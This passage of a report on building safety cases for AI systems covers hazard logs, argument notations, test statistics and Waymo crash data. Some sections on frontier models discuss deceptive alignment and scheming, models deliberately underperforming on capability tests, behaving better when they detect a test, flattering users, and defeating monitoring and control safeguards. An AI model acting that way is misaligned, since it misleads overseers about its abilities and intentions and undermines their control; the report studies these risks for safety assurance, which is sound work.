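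The manufacturer then has to confirm that each measure works, estimate the remaining risk and check that the measure has not created a new risk. Hiding the advice, for example, might delay removing a tube from a patient who is ready. If the risk is still too high and reducing it further is not practicable, the manufacturer can try to show that the benefits outweigh it. If it can't, it has to change the device, restrict its use or abandon it.

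### Why warnings and human oversight are weak

A clinician who checks the advice seems a much stronger protection than a label, but only if the clinician notices the mistake and overrules the tool. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that partial automation has so far usually relied on human oversight as a central safeguard. People often accept automated advice even when other information contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias.

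The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

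These percentages will not apply directly to a real ward, because the system was simulated and a hospital would soon stop using a product that made 12 mistakes in 40. But if mistakes were rarer, staff might miss a larger share of them because they would have less reason to be suspicious. In the ventilator example, clinicians caught 24 of 30 dangerous recommendations. If they caught only half, the same software would injure 15 patients a year instead of 6.

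Warnings do little about this, because a clinician who knows that the tool is sometimes wrong still has to work out whether it is wrong about this patient. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also found that people defer more when the advice is harder to check, which is when they most need to be careful. Some staff may also see the mistake and say nothing. Habli and colleagues point to workplaces where people do not feel safe disagreeing with the AI, and training junior doctors will not fix that if their seniors dislike being contradicted.

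### A hazard log for the ventilator tool

A hazard log records the hazards the analysts found, what the organisation did about them and what risk remains. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that such a record also include the assumptions, the methods and changes between versions. In the three invented entries below, the company has added a check that blocks advice based on old sedation data. The check cuts dangerous recommendations from 30 a year to 20.

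| Hazard | Cause | Measures | Remaining risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature advice | Old sedation data make a patient look ready | Software blocks advice when the data are old; staff run a breathing test before removing the tube | 20 dangerous recommendations, of which staff catch 16, leaving 4 injuries |
| Delayed advice | The network learned from clinicians who were too cautious | Staff give every suitable patient a daily breathing test, whatever the tool advises | 40 patients spend about one extra day on the ventilator |
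| Clinician over-reliance | The tool is usually right, so staff stop questioning it | Clinicians record their own judgment before they see the advice; the hospital runs drills with deliberately wrong advice | Staff still miss 1 in 5 dangerous recommendations |

Over-reliance belongs in the log because the hospital defined the system to include its staff as well as the software. The count of 4 injuries from premature advice already includes those caused by recommendations that staff miss, so adding the over-reliance row to it would count some harm twice. If staff began to miss 2 in 5 premature recommendations, there would be 8 injuries, and the hospital would exceed its limit of 6.

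The figure of 4 also assumes that the new check blocks a typical mixture of mistakes. Before the company added it, staff missed 6 of the 30 dangerous recommendations. If staff would have caught all 10 that the software now blocks, there will still be 6 injuries. The hospital therefore has to test the measures together.

### Hazard analysis for frontier models

Feakins and colleagues apply this kind of analysis to two hazards of frontier models. One is the ability to help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while hiding aims that its developer would reject. For each hazard, they want the developer to show how it controls the risk during development, at deployment and afterwards.

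In the CBRN example, the model has the capability because its training data include relevant material, and the data are too vast for the developer to remove the hazard completely. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Finally, whoever is responsible for the risk decides whether to accept what remains, including the side effect that human feedback can make models more inclined to flatter their users.

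The example shows how a developer could record its decisions, but it is thin as a hazard analysis. It doesn't estimate how likely an attack is before or after the measures, so nobody could compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion. It also moves quickly from the training data to the model's refusals. A developer that cannot remove all the dangerous material can still filter out some of it, and the usual order of preference would put that first, though Feakins and colleagues mention changes to pre-training elsewhere in their paper.

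Deceptive alignment is harder, and they admit its definition is less certain. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. The developer might then accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But a rate measured in tests is weak evidence about this hazard, because a deceptive model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. The developer would also need to know what harm the remaining cases could do.

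Feakins and colleagues make a stronger point about which hazards to list. A 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues concentrates on catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. Such a threshold would be odd, and developers may well learn most about how such a goal arises from cases where it has done only minor harm.

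### Do frontier safety cases start too late?

The order of preference also supports Feakins and colleagues' main criticism, that frontier safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy. Once a model is finished, changing its training data or design means repeating expensive work, so the developer's remaining options are mostly further training, filters, access limits and warnings. They want managers to consider hazards before development begins, for example whether a new architecture would perform better but make the model's reasoning harder to follow.

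The work that Feakins and colleagues criticise is slightly broader than this suggests. By their own account, Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system, and Clymer and colleagues say their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Hilton and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, discuss steps during development and ask whether current training encourages deception. Feakins and colleagues reply that these passages contain little detail.

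A better defence is that developers often cannot tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. They can identify weapons capability as a hazard early on, but they can only find out how much help the finished model would give by testing it.

Hilton and colleagues also propose a separate safety case for pre-training. Feakins and colleagues object that this would break up a process whose stages affect one another. Their objection seems too strict, because a developer could require a separate decision before each stage and still keep one hazard log throughout. A concern about the training data could then lead to a specific test before release and to monitoring afterwards.

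But starting earlier would not be enough. Habli and colleagues criticize work on frontier safety cases for considering models in isolation from the places where people will use them. A developer could study a general-purpose model from before its training until its release and never learn that nurses in one hospital skip the breathing test on busy nights, so the hospital has to find that hazard itself.

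## Building the argument from claims to evidence

The hazard log for the ventilator tool lists dangers, measures and remaining risks, but it doesn't explain why the measures together should keep injuries to 6 per 1,000 patients or fewer. A safety case needs an argument for that, and the usual ways of setting out such arguments draw heavily on the work of the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin.

### Toulmin's parts of an argument

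In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin complained that formal logic is a poor guide to how people justify conclusions in practice, for example in court. He divided a practical argument into six parts:

| Part | Role | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement to establish | Staff catch at least 4 in 5 of the tool's dangerous recommendations |
| Grounds | The facts behind it | In drills, staff caught 41 of 50 pieces of deliberately wrong advice |
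| Warrant | The rule that leads from the grounds to the claim | Staff treat advice in a drill as they would on any other night |
| Backing | Support for the warrant | The hospital does not announce the drills |
| Qualifier | The strength of the conclusion | Probably |
| Rebuttal | Conditions under which the claim would fail | Unless the unit is so busy that staff skip their own assessment |

Safety engineers call the grounds "evidence", and their term "defeater" is close in meaning to "rebuttal". The warrant and its backing make up the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

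People tend to leave out the warrant because it seems obvious, but it is often the weakest part of the argument. For example, a nurse who suspects a drill will check the advice more carefully than usual. A reviewer who reads the warrant will think of this problem much sooner than one who sees only the score of 41 out of 50. If someone disputes the warrant or the grounds, the disputed statement becomes a claim that needs its own grounds, so an argument about a real system soon grows into a tree.

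### Two notations

Engineers usually draw the tree in one of two notations. One is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has six kinds of element. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how the writer breaks a goal into smaller ones, and a solution is a piece of evidence. The other three record context, assumptions and justifications. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

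GSN also has symbols for reusable arguments. In the patterns that Habli and colleagues publish, curly brackets mark where a user has to fill in a particular system. A black square on a connecting line points to a separate argument about confidence, such as why the analysts believe their list of hazards is complete.

The other notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), has only the three elements in its name. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses CAE because newcomers can follow it more easily. The template relies mainly on two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example by treating a model's total risk as the sum of its cyber, biological and other risks. Substitution replaces a claim with one about something similar, for example by using a model's poor score on test tasks to argue that it can't do the real ones. In each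 case the writer adds a side-claim, either that the parts cover the whole or that the test tasks resemble the real ones. This side-claim is a Toulmin warrant, and it has its own box so that a reviewer can challenge it.

The word "argument" can cause confusion because Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) use it differently. Buhl and colleagues point out that in CAE it means the single step that links a claim to its support. They follow GSN and use it for the whole structure of claims beneath the objective.

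### The ventilator argument

An indented outline can hold the same content as a diagram. This one covers the hospital's claim about injuries. The hospital's other claim, that patients spend no longer on the ventilator than before, would need a separate outline.

- Top claim: When trained staff in this hospital's intensive care unit use version 1.0 of the tool for adult patients, and run a breathing test before removing a tube, at most 6 in every 1,000 patients are injured because the tube came out too early.
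  - Reasoning: An injury requires dangerous advice that staff fail to catch. The number of dangerous recommendations multiplied by the share that staff miss therefore gives the number of injuries.
  - Assumption: Staff never remove a tube too early when the tool advises waiting.
  - Claim 1: The tool gives dangerous advice about at most 20 in every 1,000 patients.
    - Evidence: Results from running the tool, including its check for old sedation data, on the records of past patients.
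    - Reasoning: Next year's patients will resemble the patients in the records.
    - Assumption: The bedside monitors are accurate.
    - Defeater: The unit has begun to admit patients after heart surgery, and the records contain almost none.
    - Response: The software refuses to advise on these patients until the company has tested it on them.
  - Claim 2: Staff catch at least 4 in 5 dangerous recommendations.
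    - Evidence: Results of drills with deliberately wrong advice.
    - Reasoning: Staff behave in drills as they do on an ordinary shift, and the wrong advice in the drills is as hard to spot as the tool's real mistakes.
    - Assumption: Staffing stays at the level it had during the drills.
    - Defeater: The check for old data may remove the easiest mistakes, so that staff face harder ones than they met in the drills.
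    - Response: None yet. The hospital will repeat the drills with mistakes that got past the check.

If both numbered claims are true, the tool causes 4 injuries per 1,000 patients, which is the figure in the hazard log and 2 below the limit. If one of the two rates were 50% higher than claimed, with either 30 dangerous recommendations or staff missing 3 in 10, there would be 6 injuries, which is still within the limit. If both were 50% higher, there would be 9. A reviewer who checked each branch separately might find each error tolerable and pass a case whose top claim is false.

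Writing the argument out also reveals a doubtful assumption near the top. Clinicians made premature removals before the hospital had the tool, and they will presumably still overrule it sometimes. Any injuries that result also count towards the limit of 6. The hospital should replace the assumption with a third claim, that such injuries number at most 2 per 1,000, and find evidence for it.

The hospital dealt with the first defeater by narrowing the operating context, which meant giving up use of the tool for heart surgery patients. The second defeater is still open. At worst, the tool itself would still cause 6 injuries, and one more from a clinician overruling it would put the total over the limit. The hospital shouldn't start using the tool until it has repeated the drills.

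### What the York methods add

Claim 1 depends on a trained model, and the outline has little to say about how the company trained it. Researchers at the University of York developed a method for that part of the case, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It combines reusable argument patterns with a process for producing the evidence while the developer builds the model. For the ventilator tool, its six stages might go as follows:

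1. Safety assurance scoping: The company works out which hazards the model can contribute to, and what the rest of the system does about them.
2. Safety requirements: It turns the hospital's limit into requirements for the model, such as dangerous advice about at most 20 in 1,000 patients, even when some readings are noisy.
3. Data management: It shows that the patient records are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
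4. Model learning: It justifies its choice of model and training method.
5. Model verification: It tests the finished model against the requirements, using records it kept out of training.
6. Model deployment: It checks that the model still meets the requirements once connected to the hospital's monitors and software.

The company would have to produce a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians, reports 34 items of safety evidence. The paperwork would let a reviewer trace a hazard on the ward to a decision made in training.

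Habli and colleagues give an example from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Sudden large changes in dose can seriously harm patients, but the model recommended them in 35 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for clinicians treating the same patients. When the researchers penalised large changes during training and gave the model information about the relative change in dose, the rate fell to 8 percent. This was still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, so anyone writing a safety case would have to explain why the remaining sudden changes were acceptable.

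According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS is meant for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, and its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness. Researchers can evidently use AMLAS for other kinds of learning, since the sepsis model learned by a different method. But a model can meet every performance and robustness requirement and still be unsafe on a ward where staff trust it too much.

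The BIG argument, from the same York group, puts AMLAS inside a larger case. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and the structure has four linked parts:

- The ethics argument asks whether benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. It rules out arrangements in which one group bears risk and gets no benefit.
- The system argument covers the equipment, the people and the organisation, both inside and outside the intended operating context.
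- The argument for a purpose-specific model uses AMLAS.
- The argument for a general-purpose model covers dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around them.

In the ventilator example, if using the tool for everyone prevented one injury overall but left older patients worse off, the hospital would have to defend that use in the ethics argument. The system argument must cover how people actually work. Habli and colleagues describe a study of intravenous drugs in intensive care, where the rules require a written prescription before a drug is given. In an emergency, staff may give the drug first and get the prescription afterwards. An AI system that always required the prescription first would follow the rules but could delay urgent treatment.

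BIG helps more with deciding where a question belongs in a safety case than with answering it. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements, and that work on arguments for general-purpose models is at an early stage.

### Three arguments for frontier models

A general-purpose model isn't confined to one setting, such as a single hospital ward, so its developer usually argues from what the model can do or tends to do. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted these arguments into types, which Buhl and colleagues adopted later that year. They illustrate the types with reasons a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant, might be in jail or might have no inclination to steal.

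An inability argument claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe even with no safeguards. For this to hold, the developer's testers must have thought of the ways people could use the model to cause serious harm, or at least have done about as well as real attackers would. They also need safe test tasks that the model would pass if it could carry out any of those plans. The model must fail these tasks even after the developer trains it specifically to pass them, and this training must bring out whatever ability the model has. The model must also remain incapable for as long as people use it, even if they find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools.

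A developer can allow for some of this with a safety margin, by showing that the model also fails at much easier versions of the tasks. But the margin shrinks as models improve, and eventually the claim becomes false. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as strong for weak models, but expect them to fail for any system able to do half of the cognitive work in a major economy, because it would probably have some dangerous abilities. The evidence can also become unreliable before the claim becomes false, since an advanced model might deliberately do badly on the tests.

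The jail corresponds to a control argument, in which the developer claims that the model could cause great harm but that safeguards such as monitoring, isolation and limits on access prevent it. The safeguards would have to work even if the model and some of its users tried their hardest to defeat them. The developer must also prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

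Control arguments hold for longer than inability arguments as models become more capable. The testers who attack the safeguards know how the safeguards work, can try again after each failure and can use AI themselves. But a model that is capable enough might find a way round that no tester had considered. Monitoring also gets harder when the model's work is too advanced for people to check easily. If the developer uses a second AI system as the monitor, it has to argue that this system is reliable, so the case no longer rests on control alone.

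A trustworthiness argument claims that a model could cause harm but reliably behaves as intended. The developer would have to show that the model behaves well across a wide range of tests and that it will continue to do so in use. The second part is harder to show because millions of users will give the model inputs that the testers never tried, and some will put far more effort than the testers did into making it misbehave. Greater capability also weakens the evidence, because a model that can recognise a test could behave well during the test and badly afterwards. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect developers to need evidence about a model's internal workings or its training, and in 2024 they found the science behind such evidence immature.

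Clymer and colleagues add a fourth type, deference, in which people rely on a credible AI adviser that vouches for the system, much as the diamond's owner might rely on the head of a security firm. The developer still has to show that the adviser is trustworthy before using this argument.

A developer can use different types of argument for the same model. When Habli and colleagues redrew the scheme in GSN, they had the developer argue about each dangerous capability separately. The developer could claim that a model is unable to help with biological weapons and rely on safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. This is sensible, but the case then has the weaknesses of every type it uses. As models improve, more of the case will have to rely on control and trust, for which Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods. They also point out that the stakes will be higher by then.

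### Evidence without reasoning

The cyber-inability template by Goemans and colleagues is a detailed attempt at the first type of argument. The top claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer describes ways the model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a technical person without security expertise uses the model to look for flaws in critical national infrastructure. To stand in for the real attack, the developer chooses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find text hidden in a computer system. Finally, the developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

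The template lists defeaters of its own argument, including that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues also declined to set a numerical limit on risk, because linking test scores to such a number would suggest a rigour that nobody had yet achieved. The illustrative case by Buhl and colleagues, by contrast, sets a limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Goemans and colleagues seem right not to set a limit, because no set of puzzles could support a figure that small without a long chain of further reasoning.

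The template has a serious gap in its treatment of new kinds of attack. It divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which covers every attack but puts all the unforeseen ones under a single claim, that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk. Three pieces of evidence sit directly beneath that claim: the developer's monitoring, its procedure for revising the safety case and its emergency plan for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects the evidence to the claim.

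Goemans and colleagues argue in their text that the developer has to watch for novel attacks because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined. This supports the claim that the developer would notice a novel attack and respond, but to conclude that the risk is acceptable, the developer also has to argue that it would respond in time. Suppose it needs two days to detect an attack and one day to withdraw the model. The risk could then be acceptable only for attacks that take more than three days to do unacceptable harm, and the developer would need some reason to think that novel attacks are that slow. The template's own defeaters include the possibility that harm arrives faster than the response and the developer's strong incentives not to shut down its product.

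A direct link from evidence to claim is sometimes acceptable, and Feakins and colleagues use such links in their own example. A test report can directly support the claim that a model scored below a certain level on a named set of tasks, because the claim hardly goes beyond the report. A claim about every attack nobody has thought of, however, goes far beyond any document the developer could attach to it.

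A hospital could easily make the same mistake by using training certificates to support the claim that staff catch at least 4 in 5 dangerous recommendations. The certificates show that everyone completed the training, but the argument also relies on an unstated assumption that people who complete it catch at least 4 in 5, which nobody has checked.

### Reusable templates and a tender system

Templates can make such gaps easier to notice. Lee, Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reviewed 112 studies for *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) and classified the claims, arguments and evidence in them. They found that many comparisons with a baseline did not define how well the baseline had been checked. At most about a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release.

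They distinguish claims that a system is safe outright or relative to another, claims that it is safe within stated limits, and claims that it is safe because of what it cannot do. Their seven families of evidence are tests and user studies, benchmark comparisons, risk models, expert judgment, formal proof, operating records and analysis of a model's internal workings. The types of argument are the most useful part for someone writing a case:

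| Type of argument | Ventilator example |
|---|---|
| Demonstrative: layers of protection together meet the criteria | The data check, the breathing test and the clinician each stop some errors |
| Comparative: the system is no worse than a baseline | Clinicians with the tool injure no more patients than clinicians without it |
| Risk-based: the estimated risk is within a limit | The estimate is 4 injuries per 1,000 and the limit is 6 |
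| Causal: the developer found and removed the cause of a failure | Old sedation data caused bad advice, and the software now blocks it |
| Capability-oriented: the system cannot do the harmful thing | The tool has no means of removing a tube itself |
| Normative: the developer followed a recognised standard | The company followed the risk standard for medical devices |

The argument types overlap, as Lee and colleagues intended, and a real case would use several. Some are stronger than others. A normative argument, for example, needs the premise that no system built to the standard poses an unacceptable risk, and few standards could support that premise.

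Lee and colleagues also offer four patterns that combine these elements for common situations: hazards that emerge only in testing, comparisons where nobody knows the right answer, systems that keep changing, and safety thresholds that may conflict. They apply the second pattern to a government pilot that scored suppliers' bids for public contracts. Normally, two people score each bid independently and then settle any differences. The pilot replaced one of them with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, which received the bid and the scoring rules but no training on past decisions. Since no bid has a provably correct score, the researchers claimed only that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

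The researchers tested this on 200 synthetic bids. Pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0 percent of the time, and human-AI pairs 2.8 percent. The researchers had set a limit of 5 percent and concluded that the government could safely adopt the new process.

The clear layout makes several problems visible. The paper uses the same symbol for the difference between the two rates, −0.2 percentage points, and for the AI pair's own rate, 2.8 percent, so it is unclear which one the limit applies to. If it applies to the difference, the AI pair could have been inconsistent 8 percent of the time and still passed. The improvement is also tiny, less than half a bid out of 200 if the percentages are shares of bids. How much such a small sample can support is a separate statistical question.

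The inference from agreement to safety and fairness is even weaker. Lee and colleagues say they also measured fairness, but the results they cite for their conclusion are about consistency. In the pilot, the AI's assessments are also meant to assist the remaining human reviewer. If that person reads them before scoring, automation bias could increase agreement while making the decisions worse. Even two independent reviewers would agree on nearly every bid if they shared a prejudice against small suppliers.

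## What test results and field data can support

The inconsistency rate in the tender pilot was 2.8 percent, or 5 or 6 of 200 bids, against a limit of 5 percent. If the true rate were exactly 5 percent, a sample of 200 would still contain 6 or fewer inconsistent bids about one time in eight. A safety case therefore has to include an estimate of how high the true rate could be, given the test results. Engineers usually give this as an upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence level.

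### The rule of three

The upper bound is easiest to work out when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a system fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent of one another. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a run without failures would be very surprising. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. The upper bound is then the value that satisfies

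(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three says that if a system has no failures in n tests, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the ventilator tool made no harmful errors in 500 patients, the upper bound would be 3/500, or 0.6 percent, which equals the hospital's acceptance criterion of 6 per 1,000. The approximation is good for more than about 30 tests. For 10 tests it gives 30 percent, while the exact answer is 26 percent.

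The 95 percent confidence level describes the test method. If hospitals tested many tools whose true error rate was just above 0.6 percent, about 1 in 20 would pass by getting through 500 patients without an error. The confidence level is not the probability that this tool is safe, which also depends on how likely it was to be safe before testing.

### Three errors in the ventilator trial

Suppose the hospital has repeated its drills and now runs a supervised trial, in which trained staff use the tool on 1,000 patients. Three patients are injured because the tube came out too early. The observed rate is 0.3 percent, half the limit.

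Three harmful errors in 1,000 patients do not show that the tool meets the criterion. If the true rate were exactly 0.6 percent, the hospital would expect 6 harmful errors but would still see 3 or fewer about 15 percent of the time. The upper bound is the rate at which 3 or fewer errors would occur only 5 percent of the time. That rate is about 0.8 percent, so the trial is compatible with almost 8 harmful errors per 1,000 patients. The trial doesn't show that the tool fails the criterion either, and 0.3 percent remains the hospital's best single estimate.

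More patients would narrow the gap between the estimate and the upper bound:

| Harmful errors in the trial | Patients needed to bring the upper bound down to 0.6% | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0% |
| 1 | 790 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1,300 | 0.23% |
| 6 | 1,980 | 0.30% |
| 12 | 3,240 | 0.37% |

Three errors in 1,300 patients would therefore just meet the criterion, provided the hospital had chosen that sample size in advance. If the hospital extends the trial because results from the first 1,000 patients were disappointing, and stops as soon as the tool meets the criterion, an unsafe tool has several chances to pass by luck.

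A good tool can also fail the trial. If its true rate of harmful errors were 0.3 percent, its chance of causing more than 3 in 1,300 patients would be over 50 percent. To give such a tool an 80 percent chance of passing, the hospital would need about 3,240 patients, which would take it more than three years. It could share the trial with other hospitals, but it would then have to argue that their staff and patients are similar to its own.

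The company can test some parts of the argument faster. It can run the software on thousands of past records to estimate how often the advice is dangerous, but it can't learn from them how staff respond. The hospital tested that in its first drills, where staff caught 41 of 50 pieces of wrong advice. With 9 of 50 missed, the upper bound on the share that staff miss is about 29 percent, well above the 20 percent in the argument. At 29 percent, 20 dangerous recommendations would injure almost 6 patients instead of 4, so the hospital needs longer drills as well as harder ones.

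### How the assumptions fail

The upper bound accounts only for chance variation in the sample. Relying on it also means assuming that the cases are independent, that they come from the population on which staff will use the tool, and that the hospital knows the rate it has to beat.

The results are not independent if the company counts recommendations instead of patients. Suppose it reports 1,000 correct recommendations, four for each of 250 patients. An unusual breathing pattern that misleads the tool on Monday will probably mislead it again on Tuesday. In the worst case, the company has only 250 independent tests, and the upper bound is 1.2 percent, not 0.3 percent. Errors can also cluster when a monitor is faulty or a night shift is short-staffed.

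The trial patients may differ from later ones. In the earlier example of unequal risk, the tool harmed 1 in 500 patients under 70 and 4 in 500 aged 70 or over. If five in six trial patients were under 70, the hospital would expect a rate of 0.3 percent. But if three quarters of next year's patients were 70 or over, the rate would be 0.65 percent, above the limit, even though the software had not changed. A larger trial with the same mix of ages would estimate the 0.3 percent rate more precisely, but would not correct for the change in patients. The hospital needs to report results by age and check whether the mix of patients is changing.

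The limit of 6 injuries per 1,000 patients came from the clinicians' own error rate, which is also uncertain. If that rate was based on 6 injuries among 1,000 patients in one year, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 13 per 1,000. This doesn't affect a claim that injuries stay below 6 per 1,000, because the limit is fixed, but a claim that the tool is no worse than clinicians depends on two uncertain rates. If the true rates were equal, patients treated with the tool would have 3 or fewer of the 9 total injuries about one time in four. Randomly assigning patients to care with or without the tool over the same months would give a fairer comparison, but it would need far more than 1,000 patients in each group.

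### How many miles would prove a car safe

A hospital can count injuries that happen several times a year, but the amount of testing needed grows quickly as harms become rarer. Road deaths, for example, are much rarer for each mile driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers.

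They started from the American death rate in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a test, *p* is 0.0000000109. The number of miles without a death needed for 95 percent confidence is

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. This estimate uses the rule of three and assumes the most favourable case, in which the fleet causes no deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average 3 deaths over the same distance and have only a 5 percent chance of none, so it would nearly always fail the test.

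If deaths do occur, the distances are far longer. Estimating a death rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that a fleet is 20 percent safer than human drivers, a developer needs about 11 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars about 500 years.

Accepting lower confidence would shorten the test. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50 percent confidence for components. That would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million, but a fleet just as deadly as human drivers would then have an even chance of passing. Measuring more common events is usually better. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. The developer would then have to argue that fewer injuries also mean fewer deaths.

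Kalra and Paddock concluded that road tests alone could not show before release that self-driving cars were safe. They suggested adding simulations, scenario tests and pilot programmes, but expected some uncertainty to remain.

### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It operates in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and publishes its crash rates next to a human baseline:

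| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. As in the ventilator trial, the upper bound for 3 events is a little under 8. That bound was too high for the hospital to rule out 6 errors, but it is far below the 58 crashes expected of human drivers. Even at the upper bound, Waymo's cars would have had about 86 percent fewer serious crashes than the baseline. A small number of events can therefore support a firm conclusion if the difference is large enough.

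The comparison depends heavily on the human baseline. Waymo calculates its baseline from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the places where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Waymo's Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes how much this weighting can matter. During early testing in San Francisco, the human crash rate, weighted to match where Waymo drove, was below the county average. After the commercial launch, it was over 30 percent above that average because the cars had moved into busier areas.

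The baseline also has to use the same unit as the fleet's data. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. Waymo counts how often one of its cars is in a crash, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make a self-driving fleet look almost twice as dangerous relative to human drivers as it is.

Human drivers fail to report many crashes, while Waymo has to report even minor ones. For the any-injury comparison, Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes and raises the human rate to match. The adjustment is a national estimate and may be wrong for a given city. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, but Waymo's rate would still be about 74 percent lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment in the serious-injury and airbag comparisons.

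Results for single cities need more care. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious crashes in three of them, because it had none, but the strength of the evidence differs greatly:

| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none if Waymo were no safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | About 1 in 36 |
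| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | About 1 in 7 |

The Atlanta result alone would not convince a careful reviewer. The overall average also hides differences between crash types. Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96 percent below the baseline, but rear-end crashes were only 48 percent below.

These are Waymo's own figures, though other researchers can download the data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is a separate analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. IIHS researchers read the crash reports and kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent below. The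 advantage was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4 percent higher than for humans, on a small sample. The IIHS injury result is reassuringly close to Waymo's own, but IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

Other operators don't publish their mileage, and federal rules don't require them to, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files crash reports, but its method can only compare the mix of crash types. If intersection crashes are a small share of a company's total, the company may have few of them or many crashes of other types.

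### Objections and events that are still too rare

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports several objections to Waymo's comparison with human drivers. One, from University of Michigan engineer Henry Liu, is that the cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Because the baseline leaves out freeways, this limits where the results apply more than it undermines the comparison. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, so its results can't support a claim about freeways.

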